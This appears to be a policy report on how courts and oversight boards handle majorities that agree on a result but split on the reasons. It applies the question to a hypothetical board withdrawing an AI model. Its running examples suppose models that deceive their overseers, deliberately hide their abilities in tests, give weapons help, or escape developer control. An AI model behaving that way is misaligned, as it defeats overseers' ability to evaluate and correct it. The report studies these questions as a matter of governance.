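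The Australian scholars George Paton and Geoffrey Sawer described the doctrinal paradox in 1947, almost four decades before Kornhauser and Sager, and recommended joint opinions as the solution. Stephen Gageler, then a judge of the High Court of Australia, and the barrister Brendan Lim are more cautious about joint opinions. In *Collective Irrationality and the Doctrine of Precedent*, they argue that a court with several members is more likely to be right than a single judge only if its members judge independently. The members may discuss the case, but each must finally follow his or her own view. The earlier calculations for members who share evidence also support this argument.

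Gageler and Lim admit that independence also makes contradictory majorities more likely. In *Commonwealth v Verwayen* (1990), a man sued the Australian government for negligence after the legal deadline, and the High Court had to decide whether the government could use the deadline as a defence. Four of the seven judges thought it could not, but they disagreed about why. Two thought the government's earlier conduct prevented it from doing so (estoppel), and two thought the government had given up the defence (waiver). The other three rejected both arguments.

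The man won 4 to 3, even though the judges rejected waiver 5 to 2 and estoppel 4 to 2, with one judge not deciding on estoppel. The votes follow almost exactly the pattern of the opening example, and we know this only because all seven judges wrote separately. If the four in the majority had signed a joint opinion mentioning both arguments, the case would have looked like a narrow but ordinary win.

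### Love v Commonwealth

Judges who give separate reasons can still tell later judges what they agree on. The High Court of Australia's *Love v Commonwealth of Australia* (2020) concerned Daniel Love, who was born in Papua New Guinea, and Brendan Thoms, who was born in New Zealand. Both had Aboriginal ancestors and had lived in Australia for many years, but neither was an Australian citizen. After each was sentenced to at least 12 months in prison, the government cancelled their visas, which made them liable to deportation.

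The Australian Constitution lets Parliament make laws about "aliens", and the government argued that anyone who is not a citizen is an alien. The Court held by 4 to 3 that Aboriginal Australians are not aliens, even if they are not citizens. Each of the seven judges wrote a separate judgment.

Three of the majority, Justices Bell, Gordon and Edelman, relied on the connection between Aboriginal people and the land. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 285* (2020) describes their judgments as similar, each reasoning that people with this connection belong to Australia and so cannot be outsiders to it. Justice Nettle reasoned that the Crown owes Aboriginal societies a duty of protection, that their members owe the Crown allegiance in return, and that a person in this relationship is not an alien.

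The difference affected who was protected. Nettle's argument covered only people whose membership was recognised under laws and customs that their society had maintained since before British rule. The other three set no such limit. The majority's positions were therefore nested in their effect, in the sense used earlier, because the group Nettle would protect fell within the larger group the others would protect, although his explanation was quite different from theirs.

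With the permission of the other three, Bell then wrote that although they expressed their reasoning differently, they agreed on one proposition, that Aboriginal Australians are outside Parliament's power over aliens. American judges in plurality decisions seldom make such a statement. The four also agreed on who counts as Aboriginal Australian, using a three-part test from *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*, a 1992 case about land rights. A person must be biologically descended from the indigenous people, identify as a member, and be recognised as one by elders or others with traditional authority.

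All four agreed that Thoms met the test. His people, the Gunggari, accepted him as a member, and he already held land rights with them. But only one elder of the Kamilaroi had recognised Love as a descendant of that group. Bell, Gordon and Edelman thought he also met the test, while Nettle wanted a lower court to establish more facts. The Court formally answered that the majority could not agree on whether Love was an Aboriginal Australian, so the Court could not say whether he was an alien.

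### What later courts took from Love

The Federal Court of Australia soon used Bell's sentence to decide another case, *Helmbright v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2021). Kenrick Helmbright, a New Zealand citizen of Tasmanian Aboriginal descent, asked for a declaration that he was not an alien, and lost. Justice Mortimer held that the agreed proposition was the binding part of *Love*. The immigration minister wanted her to apply the test in the stricter way he found in Nettle's judgment, but she held that the majority's reasoning did not require this.

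Because the proposition named the 1992 test, Mortimer thought she had to use it, even though the majority had left open whether a person could qualify in another way. Helmbright lost because, although an organisation representing Aboriginal descendants in north-eastern Tasmania recognised him, he had not proved that elders or others with traditional authority did. Mortimer added that he would have passed a 1983 case's looser test, which requires recognition by the Aboriginal community.

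She also found that the majority's differing reasons made the test hard to apply. The 1992 case was about land, and a judge who applies its test to deportation needs to know what purpose it serves there. If the purpose is to identify people who belong to Australia, recognition by a community might be enough. If it is to identify people who owe allegiance through a traditional society, the authority of the elders matters more. If an AI board agreed only on a sentence such as "a model that fails the standard deception test must be withdrawn", anyone who later redesigned the test would have similar trouble.

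The government next tried to get rid of *Love* altogether. Shayne Montgomery, a New Zealand citizen, had no known Aboriginal ancestors, but the Mununjali people had adopted him under their customs. A Federal Court judge ordered his release from immigration detention because of *Love*, and the government took the case to the High Court. The Attorney-General for the Commonwealth's *Submissions of Appellants and Attorney General for the Commonwealth (Intervening)* (2022) argued that *Love* had no binding reasoning, despite Bell's sentence.

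The argument rested on the Australian rules of precedent, which differ from the narrowest-grounds rule in the United States. As the government described them, a later court ignores the dissents and looks for reasoning that a majority of the whole court shared. In *Love*, all four judges in the majority had to share it. The government said they had used the same words for the test but meant different things by its third part. Bell had called the disagreement over Love himself one of "proof, not principle". The government replied that the four disagreed about what a person had to prove, and that this was a matter of principle.

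In *Re Patterson* (2001), the High Court held by 4 to 3 that some British subjects living in Australia were neither citizens nor aliens. According to QLS Proctor's *First Nations, 'aliens' and the Constitution*, the majority disagreed about whether such people had to have arrived before 1973 or before 1987. Two years later, in *Shaw*, the Court found that no reasoning in *Patterson* had majority support, so it abandoned the category.

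The High Court heard Montgomery's case over two days in April 2022. By then two of the four judges in the *Love* majority had been replaced, as RNZ (2022), New Zealand's public broadcaster, pointed out. But the new government elected in May dropped the appeal on 28 July, before the judges had ruled, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Changes in policy and politics not politicisation* (2022). The court therefore never decided in that appeal whether Bell's sentence was enough to make *Love* binding.

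AI boards could still copy her method, because it takes little work. Members with different reasons would each write a few paragraphs and then agree on one sentence about future cases. Where one reason includes another, as on the board that disagreed about how widely a model hides its abilities, the sentence could state the narrower one.

The four members in the opening example would find it harder. Beyond what their charter already says, they agree only that this particular model should go. They could honestly say so in a sentence, and would at least warn later boards not to look for further agreement.

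### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, publishes one unsigned decision, as the EU Court does, but the text can report disagreement. According to *Meta's Oversight Board* (Wong and Floridi, 2022), a panel of five members considers the case and drafts a decision, which the board publishes only if a majority of all its members approve it.

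Under the board's charter, panels must look for consensus, but a majority may decide if they cannot find it. The final decision may then include concurring or dissenting views. The whole board votes on a draft that contains reasons, so it approves those reasons as well as the action. This vote might reveal that the majority disagrees about the reasons, if members refused to approve ones they did not believe. But a member who cares mainly about the result could approve the draft anyway, and the rules do not require a separate vote on each reason.

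In its 2021 decision on Donald Trump's Facebook account, the board agreed that Facebook had been right to restrict the account after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, because two of Trump's posts praised people engaged in violence. A minority had a further reason, as they thought the posts also broke a separate rule against inciting violence. The majority found no need to decide that question. The Volokh Conspiracy noted at the time that neither the main opinion nor any dissent was signed.

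More often, the reported disagreement is about the result. In 2025 the board upheld Meta's decision to leave up two posts criticising the presence of transgender people in women's bathrooms and sports, though a minority would have removed them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, observed that the decision gave the minority's view nearly as much space as the majority's.

This format protects members from personal pressure while still letting the public see their arguments. Its weakness is that "a minority" could mean one member or nearly half of them. When the majority is split over its reasons, readers need the vote counts. If the AI board reported only that "some members" found deception and "some members" found weapons help, readers could not tell whether most of the board accepted either ground, or whether any member accepted both. If it reported two votes for deception, two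 for weapons help and four for withdrawal, they could work out that nobody who voted to withdraw the model had accepted both grounds. The board could publish these three numbers without naming anyone.

The Oversight Board's charter also says that earlier decisions should be highly persuasive when a new case is substantially similar. But Wong and Floridi explain that Meta decides whether a ruling on one post applies to others. The company looks for identical content in a parallel context and acts on it if it has the technical and operational capacity. In 2022, it could apply earlier rulings this way only to remove posts, not to restore them. Wong and Floridi consider Meta's control over precedent one of the board's main weaknesses and want the board to have more say.

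Disagreement over reasons would do little harm when the company only has to find posts identical to one the board objected to, because it can compare them without knowing the board's reasons. It would do more harm to the board's recommendations. In a case about a post quoting the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, the board ordered Facebook to restore the post because the rule used to remove it was too vague. The rule did not define "praise" or "support", for example, so Meta could tell from the board's reason what to rewrite. If half the majority had found the rule clear but thought Facebook had misread the post, Meta would still have had to restore it, but would have had much less reason to change the rule.

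Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so could break the law, but it only has to respond publicly to the board's recommendations. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's review of its first five years, reports that the board has made more than 300 recommendations and that Meta has implemented 75% of them. This is the board's own figure and does not show how far each change went. Still, it suggests that a company may act on a board's reasoning without being forced to, if it can tell what that reasoning is.

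Anyone can read a disputed Facebook post and judge the board's reasoning against it. If an AI board had to keep the details of its weapons findings secret, readers might take a minority view on weapons help less seriously than a fully explained view on deception.

### Whether people accept a divided decision

Judges often worry that open disagreement will make the public less willing to accept a decision. Political scientists call the willingness to accept even disliked decisions *legitimacy*. In *Courting the Public* (2009), Zink, Spriggs and Scott ran an experiment that described US Supreme Court decisions as unanimous or divided, and as following precedent or not. People were more willing to agree with and accept unanimous decisions, even when their politics inclined them to oppose the result.

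Michael Salamone, however, argues in *Perceptions of a Polarized Court* (2018) that dissent can sometimes help the Court win support, because it appeals to democratic values. People on the losing side may find it easier to accept defeat if they see that someone took their argument seriously. The two findings are compatible if unanimity persuades some people that a decision is correct and dissent persuades others that the process was fair.

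Both works are about disagreement over the result, so they offer little evidence about a majority that agrees on the result but not the reasons. The losing side can see from a dissent that it had an ally. When the majority splits over its reasons, the losing side sees instead that the winners could not agree on what was wrong, which might look like open-mindedness or like an excuse.

An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the vote the same. Every participant would read that a board had voted 4 to 1 to withdraw a model. One group would learn that all four members of the majority found the model deceptive, and another that two found it deceptive and two found that it helped with weapons. A third group would read a joint opinion that mentioned both dangers without saying which members found which. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of divided reasons, and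 comparing the last two would show what the board gained by concealing the division.

In *Lay Judgments of Judicial Decision Making* (2011), Simon and Scurich showed about 700 people court decisions with the same results but different styles of reasoning. People who liked a result cared little about how the judges justified it, but people who disliked it were sensitive to the reasoning. The experiment did not test judges who disagreed with each other. Still, it suggests that if an AI board called for a model to be withdrawn, the company and its loyal users would read the board's reasons more critically than people who already wanted the model withdrawn.

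In the opening example, the company could truthfully announce that a majority of the board had cleared its model on deception and that a majority had cleared it on serious weapons help. After *Love*, the Australian government similarly argued that the decision should not bind anyone because the majority judges had given different reasons. But the government had also lost by a single vote, and two of the judges who ruled against it had since been replaced, so we can't tell how much the divided reasons contributed to its refusal to accept defeat.

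Supporters of Meta's Oversight Board expect published reasoning to make decisions more acceptable. In *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance*, Chu (2026) credits the board with increasing transparency and influencing Meta's policies. Wong and Floridi cite the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who argues that public reasoning helps people in a diverse society accept rules they disagree with. This is plausible, but it only addresses what reasons can do, and a high rate of implemented recommendations measures Meta's response, not the public's.

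The court experiments may not predict how people would respond to an AI board. Many Americans have firm views on the questions that reach their Supreme Court, but few people will already have an opinion on whether a particular model hides its abilities from testers. They might rely more on simple signals, such as whether the experts were unanimous. Or they might expect experts to disagree about a new technology, and distrust a board that never did. Users who depend on the model for their work would have a stake in the result, so they may respond more like the people in Simon and Scurich's experiment who disliked the decision.

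New evidence can also prove a technical board wrong, which seldom happens to a court interpreting a constitution. Suppose the AI board publishes a joint opinion that mentions only deception, and researchers later show that the model had misunderstood the test. The public would probably conclude that the withdrawal was a mistake, although two of the four members had never relied on deception. If the board had reported both grounds and the votes for each, it could explain that the finding about weapons help was unaffected. It would also have to admit that only two of its five members had accepted that finding.

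## What reasons courts require from a divided body

When a public authority withdraws an AI model, the company may challenge the decision in court. By September 2026, a court had struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in a related case, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). Judges in such cases usually ask whether the authority's reasons were lawful and supported by the evidence. If the authority is a board whose majority disagrees on the reasons, judges must first decide whose reasons to examine.

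### The rule in Chenery

In American law, a court may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave for it. The U.S. Supreme Court set this rule in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. They paid about $328,000 for shares that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million in the new company. The Commission approved the reorganisation only on condition that the managers gave up these shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It said that earlier court decisions barred people in positions of trust from trading in this way, though it did not accuse the managers of dishonesty.

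The Supreme Court found no such rule in the earlier decisions. The Commission's lawyers offered the justices a better reason, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and can exploit that control even if each purchase looks fair. The Court accepted that the Commission could have relied on its own experience of such dangers. But the Commission hadn't done so when it made the order, so the Court sent the case back.

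Appeal courts treat lower courts more leniently than they treat agencies. They may uphold a judgment for a reason the trial judge never mentioned, because sending the case back for the same result would be wasteful. But Congress gives some policy choices to an agency alone, and a court that supplied its own reason for one of them would be making the choice itself. Stack (2007) points out that courts also uphold laws on grounds Congress never stated. He argues that the stricter rule for agencies comes from constitutional limits on delegated power, not only from distrust of agency lawyers.

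Three justices dissented in *Chenery*. Justice Black thought the Commission's reasons were already clear and complained that the U.S. Supreme Court was only making it "use more words". The Commission reached the same result again, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

A split majority makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose the five-member board in the opening example is an American agency. It publishes one opinion about deception, signed by members 1 and 2, and another about weapons help, signed by members 3 and 4. The company sues, and the court finds good evidence of weapons help but none of deception.

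The court could uphold the withdrawal because one of the grounds is sound. Judges already do something similar when a whole agency gives two independent reasons. In *BDPCS v. FCC* (2003), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, said that one valid reason is enough unless the agency would not have acted on it alone. But this exception seems to apply to the board. Only two of its five members accepted the weapons finding, so the board would not have withdrawn the model on that ground alone.

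A stricter court could test each group's ground and ignore the votes that rest on a bad one. Without members 1 and 2, withdrawal has only two votes and fails. If three members had relied on weapons help and one on deception, the withdrawal would have stood. This approach holds every member to the reason she gave, but it makes a split decision easier to overturn. If each ground independently had an 80% chance of surviving review, the board's withdrawal would have a 64% chance, because both grounds must survive.

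The third option is to send the case back and ask for a reason that the board accepts as a body. Members 1 and 2 might then change their minds about weapons help, or the withdrawal might lose its majority. American courts can leave an order in force while an agency reconsiders, so the model might stay withdrawn.

### Whose reasons count at the Federal Election Commission

Courts regularly face this problem with the US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law. The commission has six seats and needs four votes to open an investigation. If the commissioners split 3 to 3, they usually dismiss the complaint. The person who made it can ask a court to review the dismissal, but the court has no majority view to examine.

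A single member can cause the tie. In *Common Cause v. Federal Election Commission* (1988), the Commission's lawyers wanted to investigate five political committees for illegal coordination. Four commissioners at first agreed, but one of them, Frank Reiche, voted differently on two of the committees and did not explain why. In this and an earlier case, courts developed the rule that commissioners who vote against proceeding must publish their reasons, which courts then treat as the Commission's own.

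When commissioners block enforcement, the D.C. Circuit treats their reasons as the Federal Election Commission's own. *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Federal Election Commission* (2018) called this "a rather apparent fiction raising problems of its own". In 2020, the court applied it even to a unanimous vote. The commissioners had first split 3 to 3 on investigating five complaints, then voted 6 to 0 to dismiss them. The court took the Commission's reasons from the three who had opposed an investigation. The other three had presumably voted for dismissal only because the investigation could not go ahead. Vacancies can further reduce the number of commissioners whose reasons count. *Citizens for Responsibility v. FEC* arose when the Commission had four members, so the two who voted against enforcement supplied its reasons.

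In a footnote to the 2018 decision, the judges asked what would happen if three commissioners each voted against enforcement for a different reason. The first might think the law did not cover the conduct, the second that the evidence was too weak, and the third that the violations were too trivial to pursue. The judges left the question open because the three commissioners in that case had signed a joint statement.

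Even if the first commissioner in the footnote's example misread the law, ignoring her vote would not lead to an investigation, because there would still be only three votes for one and the Commission needs four. Congress instead allowed a court to declare a dismissal unlawful and send the case back to the Commission. If the Commission does not correct the error, the person who complained can sue the alleged violator directly.

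The choice of reason also affects whether a court can review the dismissal. Courts check how an agency interprets the law, but they generally don't review its decision that a case is not worth pursuing, a power known as *prosecutorial discretion*. In the 2018 case, the three commissioners had relied on this power, noting that the group they would have investigated was defunct and had no money. The D.C. Circuit therefore refused to review the dismissal. Judge Pillard dissented, arguing that Congress had provided for review so that deadlocks would not prevent action on serious violations.

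The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2022) applied the same principle to a complaint about Donald Trump's campaign. Because three commissioners had mentioned prosecutorial discretion "among other rationales", the court could not review any of the dismissal, including grounds it might otherwise have examined. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), the group that lost in 2018, had objected to this effect in a petition in another of its cases, quoting Judge Millett's warning about "dangerously easy evasion of judicial review" (CREW, 2021).

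A federal AI agency might get similar protection if it decided not to act against a dangerous model. It could expect less protection if it ordered a model withdrawn, because courts ordinarily review decisions that use the force of law against a company. The company's rivals and the model's potential victims could therefore find it harder to challenge a divided board's inaction than the company would find it to challenge a withdrawal.

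### Letting the votes add up

Congress solved the problem differently for the US International Trade Commission. Its six members decide whether unfairly priced imports harm an American industry, which can lead to extra duties. The law recognises three kinds of harm: an existing injury, the threat of one, and a delay in establishing a new industry. A vote for any of these counts as a vote for harm, and a tie counts as a finding of harm. If two commissioners find an existing injury, one finds a threat and three find no harm, the Commission has found harm, though no single kind has more than two votes.

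The statute itself combines an either-ground rule with an action vote. A court that upholds such a finding need not invent a shared reason, because Congress has said that none is necessary. In *U.S. Steel Group v. United States* (1996), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in trade cases, also refused to make the commissioners use one method for judging whether imports had caused an injury. Commissioners who disagree can publish separate views, so judges can still check each view for mistakes.

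Importers still need to know whether the Commission found an existing injury or only a threat, because duties can apply from an earlier date when the injury already exists. A law creating an AI board could likewise count all votes for withdrawal together, whatever their reasons, but the board would then need another way to tell the company what to fix.

### When the reasons are part of the decision

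EU law takes almost the opposite approach. In December 1988 the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined a group of companies for fixing the price of PVC plastic. The companies noticed that the text seemed to have changed after the vote, and officials had in fact added a paragraph to the reasons. The commissioners had also approved the decision only in English, French and German. They had left the Dutch and Italian versions to the competition commissioner, whose term ended on 5 January 1989, before the final text was ready.

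In *Commission of the European Communities v BASF AG* (1994), the European Court of Justice held that commissioners must adopt the reasons for a decision together with its operative part, which states what the Commission orders. The court described the two parts as "an indivisible whole". Commissioners act by majority vote and are collectively responsible for what they decide, so the court rejected the Commission's argument that they only had to agree on what to do and could leave the writing to others. After the vote, officials may correct only spelling and grammar.

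The Court wanted the companies to be sure that the text they received was the one the commissioners had intended. It also noted that judges need the reasons to review the decision. But it annulled this decision because the Commission had not authenticated the text with the required signatures, so it did not rule on the companies' other complaints.

Six weeks later, the Commission adopted a new decision against the companies (European Commission, *Commission Decision of 27 July 1994*, 1994). The European Court of Justice (2002) was still dealing with challenges to it eight years later. As in *Chenery*, the authority was able to reach the same result again.

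Under the *BASF* rule, the five-member board could not vote 4 to 1 for withdrawal and let its staff write the reasons afterwards, because at least three members would have to vote for a text that states the reasons. If members supported only reasons they believed, a draft based only on deception would fail with two votes, and the model would stay in use. A draft containing both grounds could pass by 4 to 1 if each of the four tolerated a finding she rejected. The rule ensures that a majority has adopted the reasons, but a court cannot easily tell whether a majority believes them.

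### Why juries may disagree about the reasons

American criminal juries usually announce only whether a defendant is guilty, and the jurors may have different reasons for their verdict. In *Schad v. Arizona* (1991), a U.S. Supreme Court case, police had caught Schad driving the car of a 74-year-old man who had been strangled. Under Arizona law, a killing was first-degree murder if the killer planned it or committed it during a robbery. The judge told the jurors that all 12 had to agree on the verdict, but did not require them to agree on whether the murder was planned or committed during a robbery. They convicted Schad, and the judge sentenced him to death.

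The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by 5 to 4. Justice Souter wrote for four justices that even a rule requiring unanimous juries would leave open what jurors must agree on. The Court's later decision in *Ramos* to require unanimity in state trials therefore does not by itself settle that question. Souter noted that jurors had never needed to agree on how a defendant carried out a crime. In 1898 the Court had upheld a murder conviction on a charge that the victim died by both shooting and drowning, saying that it did not matter which had killed him. Souter applied the same reasoning to the killer's mental state.

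But Souter set limits. A state could not create a single offence called "Crime" and convict a defendant because some jurors thought he had embezzled money and others thought he had driven recklessly. If a law treats two states of mind as alternative ways of committing the same offence, they should be about equally blameworthy. A long history of treating them together also helps to justify the law. Souter thought that planned murder and murder during a robbery met these standards.

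Some lower courts had used a different test, which let jurors disagree about similar acts but required agreement when the acts belonged to "distinct conceptual groupings". One court had put receiving and hiding a stolen car in one group, and selling it in another. Souter objected that a judge could just as easily group all of these acts together as trafficking in stolen cars. The same difficulty arose earlier in this report, over whether lying to testers and lying to users are one ground or two.

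The five justices in the *Schad* majority themselves disagreed on the reasons. Justice Scalia cast the fifth vote but relied on the long tradition of letting jurors disagree about the kind of murder, and thought Justice Souter's fairness analysis unnecessary. The four dissenters would have required the jury to say which kind it had found.

Courts tolerate disagreement within a jury partly because trials have other protections. A judge decides what evidence the jurors may hear and explains the law to them, and the verdict does not bind later juries. In Schad's case, the maximum penalty was also the same for both kinds of murder. The five-member board, by contrast, can act on three votes, and its two grounds require different repairs.

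Courts do consider the possible reasons behind a verdict. In *Griffin v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a guilty verdict that could have rested on either of two theories, although the evidence supported only one. The Court trusted jurors to reject a theory without evidence. But an appeal court may overturn a conviction if the judge told jurors they could convict on a legally wrong theory, because the jurors had no way of spotting the mistake.

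In *Chenery*, the Supreme Court also compared agencies to juries, but drew a stricter conclusion. If a judgment depends on a fact that only a jury may find, and the jury has not found it, an appeal court cannot find it instead. The Court said that an appeal court also cannot make a policy choice that belongs only to an agency. A jury's bare verdict implies that it found whatever the offence requires, but an agency that has to explain itself must state its findings.

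### Reasons under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, national authorities can make a company withdraw an AI system that poses a risk. Their orders must state the "exact grounds". If the company does not comply and the authority imposes its own ban, it must also tell the European Commission and the other member states what kind of breach it found, such as a banned practice or a failure to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

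A divided authority could report that two members based their decision on deception and two on help with weapons. That would state the members' reasons accurately, but it would not give a ground for the authority as a whole. EU courts have not yet settled whether an order with reasons like these would be valid.

For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Commission itself can ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine developers that refuse. The "exact grounds" rule applies here too, along with the Commission's general duty under the EU treaties to give reasons. Under *BASF*, commissioners can delegate routine measures, but not decisions that find a breach of competition law and impose a fine. By analogy, the commissioners would probably have to vote together on the text of any decision fining a developer for refusing to withdraw a model. It is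 less clear whether they would also have to vote on the original request.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Commission and can send it a "qualified alert" about a dangerous general-purpose model. The panel must include the relevant facts and its reasons in the alert. The Act leaves the procedure for issuing alerts to separate rules and does not itself specify how many experts must accept each reason. Disagreement among the experts would do less damage at this stage because an alert does not take a model out of use. The Commission could investigate both whether the model deceives people and whether it helps with weapons before deciding whether either justified action.

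### The leaked American bill

Anthropic argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should have legal authority to block dangerous AI deployments. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, a judge in Washington, D.C., would make the decision (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026), and the Commerce Department would have to bring the case. In June, by contrast, the department had restricted two of Anthropic's models by its own order under export-control law (Bloomberg Law, *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models*, 2026).

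The department would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, lists the three sources of danger that would count: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Deception is not on the list, so Members 1 and 2 of the five-member board could not get a model blocked just by proving that it lied to its overseers. They would have to show that the lying was about to lead to one of the listed disasters.

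According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had tested the model. This would largely avoid the problem in *Chenery*, because the court would make the decision itself instead of reviewing an agency's reasons for it. On appeal, the more generous rule for reviewing lower courts could apply, so the appeal judges might uphold the order on a different ground from the trial judge's. Three appeal judges could still agree on the result but disagree on the grounds.

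Even a single judge could face a version of the problem. Suppose the law allows her to block a model only if a disaster is more likely than not. She thinks the model has a 40% chance of helping to cause a biological disaster and an independent 40% chance of helping to cause a disastrous cyberattack. Neither is more likely than not, but the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.6 × 0.6), or 64%. Whether she should block the model depends on whether the legal threshold applies to each danger separately or to the total risk.

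The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Critics prefer the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, partly because the draft would make a model harder to block. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, so the final text may differ.

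### Why company boards have no such duty

*Chenery* and *BASF* apply to public authorities, whose powers come from legislation or treaties. The directors of OpenAI and Anthropic get theirs from corporate law and their companies' own rules. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts generally presume that directors acted in good faith and on proper information. Under this *business judgment rule*, a court will normally uphold a decision if any rational business purpose could explain it. The court can therefore supply a purpose that the directors never stated, which *Chenery* forbids when a court reviews an agency's decision.

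If Anthropic's directors voted to withdraw a model, two because it was deceptive and two because it could help people make weapons, a shareholder who sued would probably lose. Either concern is a rational reason to act, and the court would not need to ask which had majority support. The directors' actual reasons matter mainly when the legal presumption in their favor fails, for instance because most of them had a personal financial interest in the decision. They might then have to prove that the decision was fair, and a written record of their reasons would help.

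A statute can require even a private body to give reasons. When FINRA disciplines a stockbroking firm, federal law requires FINRA to state what the firm did, which rule the firm broke and why FINRA chose the penalty. The Securities and Exchange Commission can then review the decision. A law setting up the AI standards body that Hassabis modelled on FINRA could impose the same duty.

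## How the stated reasons decide when a shutdown ends

A court judgment usually settles a dispute for good, but an AI board that withdraws a model may have to review the same model again within weeks. The developer can retrain it, add safeguards or limit who uses it, and then ask the board to restore it. The developer wants to know the board's reasons so that it can fix the problem, while judges look at an authority's reasons to check its decision. A board can turn its reasons into *restart conditions*, the changes a developer must make before anyone may use the model again.

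### Repairing one fault out of two

In the opening example, members 1 and 2 objected to the model's deception, members 3 and 4 to its weapons help, and member 5 to neither. Suppose the developer retrains the model and convinces everyone that it no longer deceives its overseers. Members 1 and 2 now have no objection, so support for withdrawal falls from four members to two. If three votes are enough to restart a model, members 1, 2 and 5 restart it by 3 to 2, although it is as capable of helping with weapons as it was when the board withdrew it.

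The developer could have fixed the weapons problem instead. Members 3, 4 and 5 would then have brought the model back with the deception unfixed. The developer can therefore choose the cheaper repair, and a filter that blocks questions about pathogens may cost much less than making a model honest.

One can defend this result, because three of the five members never believed that the model gave serious weapons help. But two members who are outvoted may still be right. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that each member judges each ground correctly 70% of the time and that the errors are independent. Suppose also that half of all models give serious weapons help. When two members out of five find weapons help, the odds that they are right are:

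(0.7² × 0.3³) to (0.3² × 0.7³) = 0.3 to 0.7

The model therefore has a 30% chance of giving serious weapons help. The same calculation applies to deception, so when the board withdrew the model, the chance that at least one danger was real was 1 − 0.7² = 51%. Fixing the deception lowers that chance to 30%, and the model returns to use. If only one model in ten gives serious weapons help, the chance remaining after the fix is about 4.5%, which a board might reasonably accept.

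Nested grounds cause less trouble. On the board that disagreed about how widely a model hides its abilities, four members agreed that it does so in biology tests, so a majority could make fixing this a condition for restarting the model. If the developer fixed only that, the board would vote 3 to 2 to restart, with the two members who think the model hides its abilities everywhere voting against. The developer would at least have fixed the fault that a majority had found.

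Members whose reasons contradict each other may not agree on what counts as a repair. Two members of another board thought a model had failed a medical test on purpose, and two thought it lacked the ability to pass. If the model scores well after retraining, the two who thought it lacked the ability will probably be satisfied. The other two could take the same score as proof that it could have passed all along.

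### Conditions, thresholds and expiry dates

To prevent a partial repair, the board could require the developer to fix both deception and weapons help before restarting the model. The developer could fairly object that the board rejected each finding by 3 to 2, so most members think each repair is unnecessary. The repairs might also make the model less useful.

The board also has to decide who judges whether the developer has met a condition. Suppose all five members vote on each condition. Members 3, 4 and 5 will vote that the model doesn't deceive its overseers, because they never thought it did. Members 1, 2 and 5 will likewise vote that it doesn't give serious help with weapons. The developer would then meet both conditions on the first day without changing anything.

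A list of conditions therefore works only if the board writes each condition as a test whose result doesn't depend on what the members believe, or lets the members who raised a concern decide whether it has been fixed. The second option would allow two members out of five to keep a model out of use indefinitely.

A higher threshold for restarting avoids the need for a list. If a restart takes four votes, fixing the deception wins only the votes of members 1, 2 and 5, so the developer must also satisfy member 3 or member 4 about weapons. But this rule can treat identical models differently. If a rival released a new model identical to the repaired one, only members 3 and 4 would vote to withdraw it, so it would stay in use while the repaired model stayed shut down.

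The board could also give its order an expiry date, so that the withdrawal ends after, say, 90 days unless three members vote to renew it. If the developer has done nothing by then, the board renews the order by 4 to 1. If the developer has fixed the deception, only members 3 and 4 vote to renew it, and the model returns with the weapons concern unaddressed, as it would under a majority vote to restart.

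An expiry date makes more difference when votes can tie. Suppose member 5 has resigned and nobody has replaced her. Once the developer has fixed the deception, the remaining members split 2 to 2. If the order has no end date, the motion to restart fails and the model stays out of use, but if the order needs renewal, the motion to renew fails and the model returns.

The table shows what happens on the full board under each rule. It assumes that the model fails a fixed test for each danger until the developer repairs it.

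| Rule for ending the withdrawal | Nothing repaired | Only deception repaired | Both repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three votes to restart | Stays out | Returns | Returns |
| Four votes to restart | Stays out | Stays out | Returns |
| Order lapses unless three members renew it | Stays out | Returns | Returns |
| Both grounds are conditions, and the board votes on each | Returns | Returns | Returns |
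| Both grounds are conditions, and fixed tests decide | Stays out | Stays out | Returns |

A four-vote threshold and fixed tests give the same results here, but the developer knows in advance what it has to achieve only if the board uses fixed tests.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, set conditions for restarting an AI system. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. The Garante's president issued the order alone under an urgency rule, which required the four-member board to confirm it.

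The Garante gave four reasons for its order: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, it had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, ChatGPT produced false information about people, and OpenAI did not check whether its users were old enough.

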